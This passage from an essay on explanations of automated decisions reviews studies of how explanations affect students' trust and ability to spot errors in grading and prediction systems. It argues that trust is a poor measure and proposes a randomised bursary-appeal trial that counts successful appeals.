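A description of the system restored trust among disappointed students in one experiment, did nothing in another, and changed only one opinion in a third. The results may differ partly because of which students the researchers looked at. Kizilcec found no effect of explanation across all 103 students, and found one only when he separated those whose grades had disappointed them. A study that averages over all its students could miss such an effect. But averaging can't fully explain the null result of Conijn and colleagues, who did consider the gap between expected and actual grades.

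The wording also differed. The text about peer grades told students that the program corrected for harsh markers, which both described how it worked and gave them a reason to think the grade fair. Kizilcec thinks such a reason may be necessary for a positive response. A neutral account of the same calculation might have had less effect, and an account of a rule that students dislike, such as counting a school's past results, could lower their trust.

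People's responses to explanations also depend on what they can compare. The participants who saw four styles side by side noticed differences that the others missed, and those who shared snacks could see everybody else's share. Most people subject to automated decisions can see neither other styles of explanation nor other people's results. The stakes ranged from a course certificate to a bar of chocolate, and Binns and colleagues asked people to imagine decisions about somebody else. Familiarity with AI may also affect responses. Orgill and colleagues found more trust in computer graders in both of their groups than earlier studies had, and suggest that students have grown used to AI in class.

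These differences make it unsafe to conclude that either kind of explanation generally increases trust. They matter less for a right to explanation than they might seem, because the right isn't meant to increase trust.

### Why trust is a poor measure

A good explanation would raise trust in correct decisions and lower it in wrong ones, but average trust across all recipients can't show whether it did. A student whose university has wrongly refused her should trust it less. If the letter explaining the decision makes her trust the university more, the letter has left her worse off, yet it would look like a success in a survey of trust.

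Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, provide the clearest evidence that people can overlook a system's mistakes when judging its fairness. They gave 1,047 German students a full explanation of the mechanism, in the form of a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no rules, that predicted who would drop out of university. Some students saw a simple tree with two levels, and others saw one with up to five rules. The text below the tree gave its accuracy as either 95 or 65 per cent.

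The students thought the simpler tree somewhat fairer. They noticed the difference in accuracy, but it didn't affect their judgement of fairness, even though the better system would get 5 out of 100 students wrong and the worse one 35. Lünich and Keller point out that the students might have cared more if the predictions had been about them. Students who trusted their university also relied less on understanding the tree when they judged whether its predictions were fair, so a university with a good reputation could give a poorer explanation and still have its predictions seen as fair.

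People's satisfaction can also differ from how well they perform. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations on people who use predictions about business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved their performance, but they found rule-based explanations more satisfying and easier to understand. None of the explanations changed how confident they were in their decisions. Orgill and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in an earlier study of mathematics students. Students who practised with an automatic grader wrote proofs that scored 11 per cent better than those of students without it, but only about half said they were satisfied with the grader and that it had helped them.

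Measuring trust also gives controllers the wrong incentive. A lender that tested its letters this way would keep the version that upset people least. Lee and colleagues worry that organisations may give less information to the people who fare worst in a decision once they learn that the information makes the decision seem less fair. The CJEU, by contrast, tied the GDPR's right to explanation to people's ability to contest a decision, and people usually contest a decision because they distrust it.

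### Whether people notice mistakes

To measure how well people spot wrong decisions, researchers have to include decisions they know to be wrong. In a 2023 study summarised by Orgill and colleagues, Li and colleagues made an automatic grader accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Students were less likely to suspect an error when the grader marked their answers right, and wrongly accepting answers harmed their learning. Wrongly rejecting answers harmed only some students, perhaps because the more engaged ones recognised the mistake.

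Someone refused a bursary already has a reason to suspect an error, so she is better placed to spot one than a student given an undeservedly high mark. But the finding suggests that controllers can't rely on complaints to find errors in people's favour, even though such errors may deprive other applicants of a place.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on automatic fact-checking, describes a more detailed test. Participants see a claim, the AI's verdict and how certain it is. Some also get an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the uncertainty, and others neither. The AI is sometimes wrong, and participants can open the evidence, ask for more research or say that the AI is incorrect. This design can show whether an explanation helps people reject bad advice or merely persuades them to accept it.

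However, these participants are checking claims about the world and have the evidence in front of them. A decision-subject knows her own life well but usually can't see evidence of how the system treated others. Experiments on decisions about people tend to ask for opinions. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) has laypeople evaluate explanations in written scenarios. In one, a woman called Jane asks a bank's chatbot why it refused her a loan, but she never has to decide whether to appeal. The GDPR experts who judged four explanations for bank customers also gave only opinions.

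### An experiment that counts successful appeals

None of these experiments gave people wrong decisions about themselves, assigned them an outcome or a mechanism explanation at random, and counted how many got the decision reversed. A university could run such a trial on its bursary scheme. It would divide refused applicants into four groups:

- One receives an outcome explanation, such as how her grades, attendance and school counted and what would have changed her result.
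- One receives a mechanism explanation, with the formula, the pass mark and the reasons for the weights.
- One receives both.
- One receives the usual short refusal.

This would separate the two explanations, which the peer-grading experiment could not do. Every participant should be able to see their own record, because otherwise the trial might show only that people find typing errors more easily when they can see what somebody typed.

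The main result would be the share of all wrongly refused applicants who win an appeal, including those who never make one:

share who win = share who notice a problem × share of those who appeal × share of appeals that succeed

Suppose 60 per cent of people who receive one letter notice a mistake in the decision, half of them appeal, and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, so the letter helps 24 per cent of recipients. With another letter, 50 per cent notice the mistake, 80 per cent of them appeal, and 80 per cent of the appeals again succeed. The second letter helps 32 per cent, although fewer people spot the mistake. Without separate figures for each step, nobody would know whether the first letter had confused people, reassured them or made them feel that complaining was pointless.

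The staff who decide the appeals shouldn't know which letter an applicant received, and they should count appeals against correct refusals too. The same applies to a trial of the what-if questions that Huang and Grote propose.

The trial should include faulty rules as well as faulty records. Applicants who discover a faulty rule can tell other applicants, so for those errors it would be better to assign the same type of letter to everyone in a school or region than to assign letters person by person.

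Such a trial would have to be large. If one letter helped 20 per cent of wrongly refused people and another helped 30 per cent, researchers would need about 290 wrongly refused people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or 1,160 across four groups. If one refusal in twenty is wrong, someone would have to recheck about 23,000 refusals to find that many. Assigning whole schools rather than individuals would raise the number further.

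It would also be wrong to leave people with decisions that the researchers know are mistaken. Once the appeal period ended, the university could correct every remaining error and send everybody the full explanation, provided the money would still be useful by then. Where the law already entitles applicants to an explanation, the university couldn't lawfully withhold one for the trial.

A cheaper version would use invented applications with planted errors, so the researchers would know every mistake in advance, and would pay participants real money for each successful appeal. It could also include a group that receives no explanation. But participants would know less about an invented applicant than people know about themselves, and they would have less to lose by appealing. The full version might work best at an exam board, which makes enough decisions, already handles appeals, and can ask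 a second examiner to re-mark scripts from students who did not appeal.
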